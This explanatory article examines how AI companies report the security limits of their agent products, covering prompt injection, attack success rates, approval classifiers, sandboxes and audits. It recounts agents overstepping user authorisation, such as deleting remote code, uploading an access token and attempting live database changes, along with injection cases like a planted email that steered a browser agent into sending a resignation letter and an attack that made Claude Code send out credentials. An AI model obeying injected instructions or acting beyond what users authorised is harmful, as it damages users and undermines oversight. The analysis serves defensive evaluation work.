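# How LLM companies report the security limits of their products, and when to believe them

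## What companies say about the security of their own LLM products

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell products built on large language models (LLMs), which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce text. Each product combines a model with tools it can call (such as a browser, a command line or a mailbox), filters that screen inputs and outputs, and permissions that determine what the product may do without asking. Two products with the same model can therefore differ widely in security. Companies also publish accounts of how well their products withstand attacks and errors, ranging from open warnings to reported failure rates of zero.

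An agent is an LLM product that takes actions, such as running commands, browsing or sending email. In the registration statement it filed in October 2026 for its stock-market listing, Anthropic described agents as systems that complete multi-step tasks with limited supervision, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. This changes what security has to cover, because a chatbot's bad answer has no effect until a person acts on it, while an agent with the same fault may already have acted. Anthropic told investors that agents could delete data or complete financial transactions "before effective intervention is possible", as NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* reported.

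Some of this damage happens without an attacker. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which an automated check replaces the user's approval of individual actions by Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The post lists mishaps from an internal log: an agent deleted remote copies of code after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another attempted changes to a live database. A company reporting on an agent therefore has to account for harm from both misjudgement and attacks, and a published figure may cover only one.

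### Prompt injection and the terms of measurement

In a prompt injection attack, instructions hidden in the content a model reads redirect it from what the user asked. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a harmless demonstration on the company's browser agent. A user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, but the inbox contains an email, planted for the test, with instructions for the agent. The agent follows them and sends the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead of writing the reply.

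The weakness exists because the user's request and the email reach the model in one stream and in the same format, so it has no reliable way to tell instructions from material it should only read. A press article republished by SoylentNews (2025) gives this explanation and calls the flaw unsolved. Web pages, attachments, calendar invitations and shared documents can carry instructions in the same way.

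Companies and researchers usually express resistance to these attacks as an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that succeed in a given test against a given configuration. The rate depends a good deal on both. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a large public competition and divides successful attacks by all attempts on a model. The rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attempt counted as a success only if it passed every applicable judge. One judge checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and another checked the visible reply against further criteria, such as whether it concealed the attack. About 16% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the first judge, and roughly half of those also passed the second. Counting the harmful action alone would have nearly doubled the model's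 reported rate.

The choice of judge can also change the result, even when the definition of success stays the same. *INFUSE* (2026) tested prompt injection across several model families and found an average attack success rate of 19.6% with a language model as judge and 15.4% with a rule-based check.

The choice of attacks matters even more. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded against any configuration on a selection of existing test cases, and attributes this to the use of a recent model. On new cases generated for the study, attacks on the undefended configuration succeeded 17.5% of the time. Two of the defences each reduced this to 7.5%, but the product could still do 90% of its tasks with one and only 40% with the other. A low attack success rate may therefore come from a product that can do little, so it should be reported with a measure of usefulness.

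All of these rates depend on who is attacking. A rate measured with a fixed list of attacks gives little evidence about an adaptive attacker, who changes method in response to the defence. OpenAI built an automated attacker for Atlas that learns from its own successes and failures, and said it did so partly because adaptive human attackers behave in a similar way.

Some safeguards are classifiers, which are models that judge whether an input or an action is safe. They let some dangerous actions through and block some harmless ones. The classifier in Anthropic's engineering post missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user had authorised, and it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. A faster first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the dangerous actions but blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, so the company accepted more misses in return for fewer interruptions. The 17% figure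 is imprecise because it represents only about nine misses, and a conventional 95% interval for nine out of 52 runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

A security boundary is a limit enforced outside the model that the vendor promises to defend, and to fix as a security flaw if it fails. The closest example in Anthropic's post is the sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps the agent's tools away from the rest of the machine whatever the model does. Each new capability has to be configured in the sandbox, however, and any task that requires network access breaks the isolation. If an agent escapes from a sandbox that the vendor has promised to defend, the vendor has to fix it, whereas a bad action that gets past a classifier falls within an error rate the company has already announced. Vendors do not always make clear which kind of safeguard they are describing.

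Anthropic ends its engineering post by asking users to stay aware of the risk that remains after all safeguards are applied (residual risk) and to use judgement about which tasks they let the agent run alone. This leaves part of the security decision with the customer.

### Where a company reports on itself

A company's statements about its product's security lie scattered over several kinds of document, with different writers and different readers.

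| Document | Who writes it | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| System card (published with a model; reports its tests and their limits) | The developer's research and safety staff | Researchers, regulators, technical customers |
| Engineering post | Named engineers | Developers who use the product |
| Launch announcement | Product and marketing staff, often with engineers | Customers and the press |
| Product documentation | Product and support staff | Users setting up a feature |
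| Terms of service | Lawyers | The customer, as a party to a contract |
| Securities filing | Executives and lawyers | Investors and the securities regulator |

The divisions are less firm than the table suggests. John Hughes, who wrote the engineering post on auto mode, also contributed to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that the setting had become standard on most of the company's plans. The announcement combines test results with customers' endorsements and a figure for increased output, and says near the end that auto mode "does not eliminate risk". Spoken claims tend to be less careful. At a conference the month before the announcement, Cat Wu of Anthropic said "we've pretty much mitigated every attack" and promised evaluations within weeks, in an exchange published by the developer Simon Willison (2026).

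A limitation statement is a company's published account of what its safeguards do not cover or how often they fail. These statements affect what users do most directly when they appear in product documentation. When Anthropic gave its assistant the ability to create files in September 2025, it warned that the feature "may put your data at risk" and advised users to monitor their chats closely. An expert quoted in an article on SoylentNews complained that this advice amounted to "unfairly outsourcing the problem to Anthropic's users". The opposite fault is the overclaim, a safety claim stronger or broader than its evidence supports.

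Terms of service contain little about security, but they help determine who pays when it fails. Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service*, for example, govern a school's use of the company's tools, documentation and services. Anthropic told investors that the caps on liability in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over what autonomous agents do, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*.

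The law requires the securities filing, unlike the other documents, because any company that wants to sell shares to the American public must disclose its risks. Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, Boston 25 News reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic concedes in the filing that its classifiers and monitoring systems may be circumvented, outdated or inadvertently disabled, and that it cannot guarantee the adequacy of its safeguards, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The length alone proves little about candour, because companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks, as Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings at the University of Florida, observed in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

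Some developers now also publish periodic reports that rate the danger their models pose. Anthropic's first, from February 2026, rated the risk "very low". The company later raised the rating to "low" after finding that it had overlooked the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the correction. Anthropic was willing to revise its own account, but no outside reader could have seen why the first version was wrong.

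### Who does the testing

The tests behind any of these documents may deserve very different amounts of trust. A self-assessment is a safety or security evaluation that a company carries out on its own product and reports itself. Its advantage is that the company has access outsiders lack. OpenAI's automated attacker, for example, could read the browser agent's reasoning traces, which the company does not show to outsiders, and OpenAI expected this to help it find attacks before others did. The disadvantage is that companies often publish too little detail for others to rerun the tests. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results and examined 180 pairs of model and benchmark (a standard test) that both the developer and an outside party had reported. On average, the outside reports included 16.6% of the basic settings needed to rerun the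 test, and the developers' reports included none.

A commissioned evaluation is a test run by an outside firm that the assessed company chose and hired. Anthropic's announcement on auto mode relies on one, for which the company commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack several agents, both Anthropic's and a competitor's, with scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. The announcement calls this "an independent evaluation". The term fits the scenarios, since Anthropic could not prepare for them, but it fits the arrangement less well, because Anthropic picked the firm and published the results in its own post.

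An independent review, in the stricter sense, is one whose scope, reviewer and publication the assessed company does not control. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. According to the paper, most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products, so reviewers are free of company control but see little. When a developer does open its systems to reviewers, it usually does so under a custom contract and can then substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The paper proposes audits that combine independence with deep access to non-public information. It grades these audits in four levels of assurance, places the best current practice at the lowest, and describes the top two as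 not yet feasible.

The amount of outside checking varies by subject. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party, not necessarily the developer, had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their collection. Results reported only by the developer made up 0.8% on safety benchmarks but 15.1% on agent benchmarks, so the developer is more often the only source where the product takes actions. These figures cover models on standard tests, so they indicate at best indirectly how often anyone checks a finished product with its filters and permissions in place.

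People hold four views on how a company should describe the security of its products and how far to believe it. Some think it should say plainly that its product is not fully secure, as OpenAI did when it wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Others accept strong claims if measurements support them, as in Anthropic's case for auto mode. A third group trusts only independent review, because a company decides what it tests and publishes. A fourth also distrusts admissions of weakness, which can reduce the blame a company faces and make it look honest while doing it little harm. The groups disagree about whether test results hold for attacks nobody has tried yet, whether a reviewer engaged by the company can be relied on to contradict it, whether an admission hurts the company enough to count as evidence, and whether commercial and legal pressure leads companies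 to claim more than they know.

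## The case for saying that a product is not fully secure

Security teams usually estimate how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do, reduce both as far as is practical, and decide whether to accept the remaining risk, rather than sorting systems into secure and insecure. To them, an admission that an LLM product can fail is a normal part of describing it, and a promise that it cannot fail suggests that the vendor has misunderstood the problem. Some vendors agree. Mick McNeil, chief executive of the agent company Deliverance AI, told The Next Web that "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection" (Constantin, 2026, *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*). McNeil has something to gain from this position, since he also holds banks accountable for their agents' failures, but the technical case does not depend on his word.

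### Why no guarantee is available

Prompt injection is hard to prevent because an LLM receives the user's request and everything else it reads as a single stream of text. The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) set out its position in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C, one of its technical directors. The post compares prompt injection with an old attack on databases, in which text entered into a form runs as a database command. Databases process commands and data differently, so developers could fix that flaw by making the software keep the two apart, and the attack is now rare. An LLM doesn't process instructions and data differently. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text before it, and a recruiter's instructions and a candidate's CV are both just text. David C therefore thinks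 it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection as completely. He calls the LLM an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program with privileges that someone less privileged can trick into acting for them.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn this explanation into a proof. A model converts every token into a list of numbers, and it uses the same conversion for a trusted instruction and for an untrusted web page, so a common word such as "write" starts out identical in both. Suppose that someone has to work out from the numbers alone whether a piece of text is trusted, and that trusted and untrusted text are equally likely. The lowest error rate any method can achieve is

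P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the numbers for trusted text differ from those for untrusted text. TV is 0 when both follow the same distribution and 1 when they never overlap. With TV at 0.98, even the best method would misjudge 1% of cases, and the error falls to zero only if there is no overlap at all. The model also mixes the numbers from untrusted text into the calculation that decides whether to refuse a request or use a tool. Training cannot close the gap completely, because it covers a finite number of examples while an attacker can express the same content in an unlimited number of ways. Pant and colleagues conclude that no defence operating only inside such a model can guarantee that the wording or encoding of untrusted text will never change what the model does.

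The proof uses shared vocabulary to establish the overlap, but this works only for the numbers at the model's input. Decisions depend on numbers deeper in the model, which also reflect position and context. The preprint assumes that these overlap too, and defends the assumption by citing published attacks that worked on major models. An error rate above zero could also be extremely small. The preprint therefore gives a vendor good reason not to promise perfection, but it doesn't estimate the risk. It also doesn't cover systems in which a separate mechanism outside the model decides which tools the agent may use, and in those a vendor may still be able to make a firm promise.

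Companies can change a model to make prompt injection less likely to succeed, but they can't rule it out. Training the model to give more weight to trusted instructions reduces the risk without eliminating it, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the research. Researchers have tested this training mainly on standalone models, and much less on deployed agents. Companies can also mark untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, a technique called spotlighting, but the marks do not isolate the text. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to get past twelve recent defences, including spotlighting. Filters that block known phrases do little better, and David C warns against relying on them because attackers have endless ways to rephrase.

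Retraining a model on a larger number of successful attacks does not necessarily make it more secure. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (2026) describes a comparison of two automated attack tools by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. One tool found 7,132 working attacks on a small model and the other found 4,282. The team retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tried unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks chosen for their known weakness. The copy trained on the larger collection failed on as many as 19 tasks, and the other copy on at most 11. The test is small, but the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. The researchers suspect that the more productive tool had mostly reworded a few techniques. Their own method,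 which rewards a tool for finding new techniques, kept the success rate of off-the-shelf attacks below half a percent on average, but attackers who kept revising for about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 weak tasks.

More testing cannot turn results like these into a guarantee. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) explains that a failure shows a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because it may still fail later. Herley, a Microsoft researcher, had used a six-character password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. Those years do not prove the password safe, and more years without incident would not refute someone who calls it unsafe.

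He considers several ways around this problem. A company can define security as meeting a list of goals, which testers can check, but an attacker may do something that is not on the list. It can instead define security as the impossibility of a bad outcome, but nobody can observe that either. It can also prove a property mathematically, but every such proof relies on assumptions about what an attacker can and cannot do. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* illustrates what such a proof can establish. It covers agents that plan their steps before carrying them out, and it counts an agent as secure if prompt injection lets an attacker learn nothing that a reference agent would not already leak. The method allows for the worst possible behaviour by the model, so the assurance comes from the design around the model and holds only within the stated threat model.

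Herley's argument is also a problem for companies that admit weakness. A claim that something is insecure can never be proved wrong, which he considers a defect. "Our product is not fully secure" is consistent with a break-in every day and with one in a century, so a company can publish the sentence without risk of contradiction, and the customer learns little from it. He proposes stating the conditions under which a safeguard should make a visible difference, so that others can look for evidence that it doesn't. *Guarantees in Security* (2024), a philosophical paper, similarly proposes refining security claims through counterexamples, so that each new failure leads to a more exact claim. By this standard, an honest admission has to include a claim that could turn out to be false.

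### What OpenAI conceded about Atlas

OpenAI published its post on the Atlas browser on 22 December 2025, shortly after releasing a security update for the browser's agent. Its own automated testing had found a new class of prompt injection attacks, and the company had retrained the model in response. OpenAI doubted that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection, and conceded that the agent may meet untrusted instructions across an "effectively unbounded surface area". It added that a misled agent could do roughly whatever the user can do in a browser, including sending money and deleting files in the cloud.

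The post also contains the sentence "The nature of prompt injection makes deterministic security guarantees challenging". A deterministic guarantee holds every time, and a model that behaves differently from one run to the next cannot offer that by itself. "Challenging" understates the problem, and is milder than the NCSC's language two weeks earlier. OpenAI's comparison with online scams is more informative, because nobody expects scams to end and attackers will keep adapting. The company says it wants users to trust the agent as they would trust "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". Such a colleague can still fall for a good scam, so meeting this goal would not guarantee security.

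OpenAI describes a cycle of finding attacks, retraining the model and adjusting the safeguards around it, rather than guaranteeing security. It reports "early promise" and expects the cycle to reduce real-world risk materially. The post gives no attack success rate from before or after the update, so a reader cannot check how much the retraining helped.

OpenAI's advice to users follows from its admission that the agent is not fully secure. It tells them to let the agent browse logged out when the task allows it, or to log in only to the sites the task needs. It also tells them to check each confirmation request before the agent sends an email or completes a purchase, and to give narrow instructions, because a request to deal with the whole inbox leaves more room for hidden content to steer the agent. Limiting logins works even if the model fails, because the agent cannot act in an account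 it cannot reach. The other two measures depend on the user's attention and on the model's behaviour. OpenAI says that narrow instructions make attacks harder but does not say by how much, and in Herley's terms a recommendation without a testable effect makes no claim. Critics object that such advice shifts responsibility to users, while the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls securing agents "a shared responsibility" in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026).

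A follow-up, OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026), moved the emphasis from catching attacks to limiting their effects. It reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble attempts to deceive a person, and that filters placed between the agent and the outside world usually miss them. Spotting such an attack is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the context needed to judge it. One attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked half the time in testing. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so it caps the amount the worker can refund. In ChatGPT, a separate mechanism looks for information from the conversation that is about to go to a third party, then either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer.

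### Capping the damage

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes a design based on the same idea. Its engineers separate the likelihood of a failure from its "blast radius", the most damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood, but the blast radius grows as agents gain more access. The engineers write that a year earlier they would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but now they routinely grant it. They also write that protection in the model layer "will never be 100% effective", so something outside the model has to limit the harm when it fails.

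Asking the user to approve an agent's actions is a weak safeguard. In Anthropic's usage data, people approved about 93% of the permission prompts in Claude Code and paid less attention as the prompts accumulated. This undercuts OpenAI's advice to review every confirmation carefully, at least for agents that ask often. Anthropic responded with a sandbox that blocks network access by default and lets the agent work freely inside, which cut prompts by 84%.

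Anthropic's engineers also isolate an agent more strongly when its users are less able to judge what it is doing. A developer can usually read the commands that Claude Code proposes. Users of Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent for general office work, often cannot, so Cowork runs its code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one. Code in the virtual machine can reach only the folder the user has chosen. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, so the agent cannot leak them, whether because of an attacker, a careless user or a mistake by the model.

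The post then lists failures, the starkest from a controlled internal exercise in February 2026, in which an attack reached Claude Code through an employee's own request. Anthropic repeated the attack 25 times, and the agent sent login credentials to an outside address in 24 of them. The model's safeguards are designed to detect departures from what the user wants, so they missed an instruction that came from the user. Only limits on the agent's file access and network traffic would have stopped it. The result measures how reliably this one attack worked, not how often attacks succeed in general.

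Other failures occurred at the boundaries themselves. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a project's code run before the user had agreed to trust the project. Another outsider showed that an attacker could get files out of Cowork through an online service that the product must be able to reach. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated", the engineers write. The isolation software that Anthropic had taken from elsewhere held, but a component it had written itself failed. Isolation also kept out the monitoring software that business customers run on their computers, which the company had not foreseen. Administrators can now retrieve logs afterwards, but they cannot watch the agent live.

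These cases suggest that a hard boundary may not always make up for the model's weaknesses, because it can have holes its designers may not know about. But Anthropic could repair these holes once outsiders had found them. It stopped a project's code from running until the user had consented, and it closed the file route by checking whose account the data was going to.

One objection to publishing such failures is that it helps attackers. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) argues that defenders have to commit to their rules first and attackers can then study them and adapt, so every published defence becomes a target. On this view, keeping some defences secret may have tactical value, although security specialists generally discourage relying on secrecy.

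The objection is stronger against publishing technical details than against admitting weaknesses. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and attackers learn nothing when a company says its agent is vulnerable to it. The text of a working attack, however, can be a hazard in itself, as Anthropic discovered after its exercise. Staff shared the successful prompt in an internal chat, and a colleague pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat. The team then added a marker to detect whether any agent picked up the prompt. Anthropic's post gives the result and the lesson without reprinting the prompt, and OpenAI updated Atlas before showing the attack that led to the update. Publishing failure rates for each type of attack would still carry some risk, because it would show attackers where to start. A company can reduce that risk by describing threats in broad classes and withholding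 details of a specific flaw until it has fixed it.

### Whether to ship a product with a flaw nobody can remove

If prompt injection cannot be completely fixed, a sceptic may conclude that companies should not release agents at all. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reported that OpenAI's concession raised doubts about whether agents can ever operate safely on the open web.

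The NCSC says organisations should treat prompt injection as a residual risk that no product can remove, and David C adds that if a system cannot tolerate that risk, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs". To judge this, he suggests imagining the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He also repeats a rule from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that an LLM processing information from someone should have no more privileges than that person. An agent that reads email from strangers should therefore not have tools that its owner would refuse to give a stranger. Operators should also log the agent's actions, because an attacker will probably need several tries and the failed ones may give a warning.

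This test would rule out some products and allow others, but the sceptic's worry remains. David C notes that attacks on databases peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites, and that safer defaults took hold only after a decade of breaches. He fears the same pattern as companies build LLMs into most applications.

Anthropic's engineers say the company held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it judged that the model could do too much damage. They expect similar models to become suitable for wider release as defenders strengthen critical systems. They also argue that not deploying agents means giving up more as agents take on work that once needed a whole team. Anthropic earns money from deployment, so outsiders have reason to check how it weighs the risks and benefits.

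OpenAI's withdrawal of Atlas does not test the objection. In July 2026 the company announced that it would retire the browser on 9 August. According to BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2026), its reasons were that persuading people to change browsers was harder than adding features to the ones they already used, and that building a browser did not play to its strengths. Engadget's *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app* (2026) explains that OpenAI divided the browsing functions between the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. Those functions are still exposed to hostile web pages. Users cannot judge how well the replacements resist attack from a statement about Atlas, however candid.

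### From a slogan to a limitation statement

Suppose a vendor advertises an agent as "protected against prompt injection". The phrase does not say which attacks the vendor has in mind or how many of them succeed, and if one does succeed, the vendor can reply that it never promised complete protection. The NCSC's post tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer vendors who understand how they reduce it. Anthropic's figures for one of its models, Claude Opus 4.7, are detailed enough to show what a better statement could look like. The wording below is an illustration, not Anthropic's own:

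On Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which tests susceptibility to prompt injection, about 0.1% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded. An adaptive attacker given 100 attempts succeeded 5–6% of the time. These figures are for the model, not for any particular product with its own filters, permissions and connected services. They also exclude harmful instructions that the user passes on, data that leaves through a service the product is allowed to use, and mistakes the agent makes without an attacker. Users can reduce these risks by giving the agent only the files and accounts the task requires, keeping passwords out of its reach, and blocking network access it does not need.

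The configuration comes first because the benchmark tested a model, while customers buy a product built around it. Filters may lower the attack success rate and a new connection to a mailbox may raise it, so a vendor should test the product as it ships. The 17% miss rate of Claude Code's automated approval check can't replace that test, because it covers cases where the agent oversteps on its own rather than because of an attack.

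An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts the attacker was allowed. The two figures for Opus 4.7 on the same benchmark differ by a factor of 50 or more because risk accumulates when an attacker can try again. A vendor that published only the 0.1% would be reporting only the risk from an attacker who tries once. Vendors should also state how many separate tests each rate is based on, since 0.1% could be one success in a thousand tests or a hundred in a hundred thousand. Anthropic's post does not include the number of tests or describe how varied the attacks were. Variety matters because the experience of the Waterloo team and its partners suggests that thousands of successful attacks can be a few techniques in different words.

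The exclusions come from failures that Anthropic had already found. A customer who read only the benchmark result would not know that an attack could come through an employee's own request, or that data could leave by an approved route. Stating these exclusions is somewhat embarrassing for the vendor, but it helps customers protect themselves. An employer who knows about them can train staff to question unexpected requests to run a prompt, and can ask which outside services the agent can reach.

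The final instruction has to work even if the model fails. Telling customers to watch the agent closely relies on a kind of attention that fades with use, according to Anthropic's approval data. Withholding a password or blocking a connection takes one decision and still protects the customer when nobody is watching. The advice also has to suit the reader, since an office worker may need an administrator to configure a network.

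A statement written this way can be proved wrong, as Herley's argument requires. If an outside tester ran the same benchmark on the same model and found that 3% of single attempts succeeded, the vendor would have to explain the difference or correct the figure. The statement also needs a date and the exact version of the model. OpenAI replaced the model behind the Atlas browser's agent with a retrained one for every user, so any rate measured before that update described a product that people could no longer use.

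## The case for strong safety claims backed by measurement

A company can also describe its product as less safe than it is. Suppose a vendor says only that its automated check misses some dangerous actions. A customer may then turn the check off and go back to approving each action by hand, which is less safe if people miss far more than the check does. Those who accept strong safety claims therefore ask how a safeguard compares with what people do without it. Such a comparison also meets Herley's standard, because a new test can prove it wrong.

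Anthropic made the argument on 7 August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. The company said auto mode "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure it had tested.

### What auto mode replaces

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the user has to approve most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Auto mode hands most of these decisions to a classifier. According to the design Anthropic published in March 2026, actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later in the project's history. Most other actions go to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It does not receive the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could lead it to a bad decision. It also does not receive the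 files and web pages the agent has read, because they may contain prompt injections. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic says that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This is weak evidence on its own, since most prompts probably concern harmless commands, as the company acknowledges. The contrast with plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, although they may do so because they dislike the approach rather than because it is dangerous.

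Many users had also stopped the prompts from appearing. By June 2026, about 48% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that in practice let the agent run almost any command without asking. Auto mode suspends these broad rules while it is on. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off. Without a classifier, these users would often have had no check at all.

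### The study of 1,053 testers

To measure how well people review permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command didn't run even if the tester approved it.

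The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so adding their review would have caught about one in twenty of its misses.

Testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. But fatigue explains only part of the result, because even fresh testers approved roughly five out of six dangerous commands.

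The testers may have been careless because the code was not theirs and they had nothing to lose if a file was deleted. A developer working on a live database has more reason to read the prompt. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. The study probably understates how careful people are with their own work, but developers would have to catch dangerous commands at more than six times the testers' rate to match the classifier.

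The 89% is less reliable as a measure of the classifier itself. Anthropic does not say how many different commands the vendor used, and a thousand trials of a few commands give much less information than a thousand different commands. The commands were also "clearly dangerous" and replaced whatever the agent had proposed, so the session probably contained little that looked like permission for them. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the study, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

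Willison accepted the main conclusion. He wrote that asking people to approve an action every few steps clearly does not lead to safe behaviour, but he pointed out that the classifier would have let 11% of the commands through.

### Real sessions and deliberate attacks

Anthropic's second comparison uses real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic says the gap held at every level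 of severity it tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many sessions the safety systems flag as well as on how many go wrong. Suppose the two modes are equally safe, with 63 of every 100,000 sessions in each ending in serious harm. If the systems flag 1,000 of the manual sessions and 2,625 of the auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Auto mode would look more than twice as safe only because the systems had flagged more of its harmless sessions. A difference in flagging could also hide part of a real advantage. The announcement does not give the number of sessions of either kind, so readers cannot tell whether the comparison is biased, or in which direction.

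Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was not yet the default. People who try a new setting may differ from those who don't, and may use it for different tasks. The use of a model to grade sessions adds more uncertainty. If the model made the same errors in both groups, they would tend to make a real difference look smaller rather than create a false one. But records of auto mode sessions may include the classifier's refusals, which could influence the grades. The company could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing harm per session in each mode, along with a sample of sessions graded by people.

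Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, test the classifier against deliberate attacks. Apollo's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the pilot, which included inserting failures of varying severity into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic recommendations and a set of successful attacks. Anthropic then changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects, such as whether a code repository is public.

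Apollo tested the new version on a held-out set of attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. According to Anthropic, the classifier now caught about half of the held-out attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over the shared and held-out attacks together, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The held-out result is good evidence that the changes did more than block the particular attacks Apollo had shared. The 7% is weaker evidence because it also counts attacks that Anthropic had studied while making the changes. If the miss rate on the held-out set had also started at 12%, the reported gains and losses would have brought it to just under 8%. The held-out test does not measure what an adaptive attacker could do after studying the new version.

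Apollo Research's own account gives no miss rates, so the figures depend on Anthropic's announcement. Apollo does say that Anthropic implemented the recommendations. It also lists problems that any developer of such a check faces, including how to decide what counts as a user's authorisation when the agent works for hours or days.

### Why the miss rates differ

In March, Anthropic called the 17% miss rate on 52 real actions "the honest number". The August announcement neither repeats nor updates that result. (The testers' 17% early in a session is an unrelated figure, a catch rate.) On 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside, the classifier missed only 5.7%.

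Outside researchers have measured a much higher miss rate. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the request left the scope or the risk unclear. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

| Cases | Number | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions beyond the user's authorisation (Anthropic, March) | 52 | 17% |
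| Artificial attempts to send data outside (Anthropic, March) | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Deliberately ambiguous tasks (Ji and colleagues, April) | 253 actions, some harmless | 81.0% |
| Clearly dangerous commands from the tester study (Anthropic, August) | 1,053 | 11% |
| Attacks by Apollo Research, before and after changes | Not given | 12%, then 7% |

Each set contains different cases, and the classifier does much worse on some kinds than others. It usually has the most trouble determining whether the user has agreed to an action. In most of the misses that Anthropic's engineers examined in March, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it could treat a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the stored history. The engineers had tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions,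 but every change they tried made the classifier worse overall.

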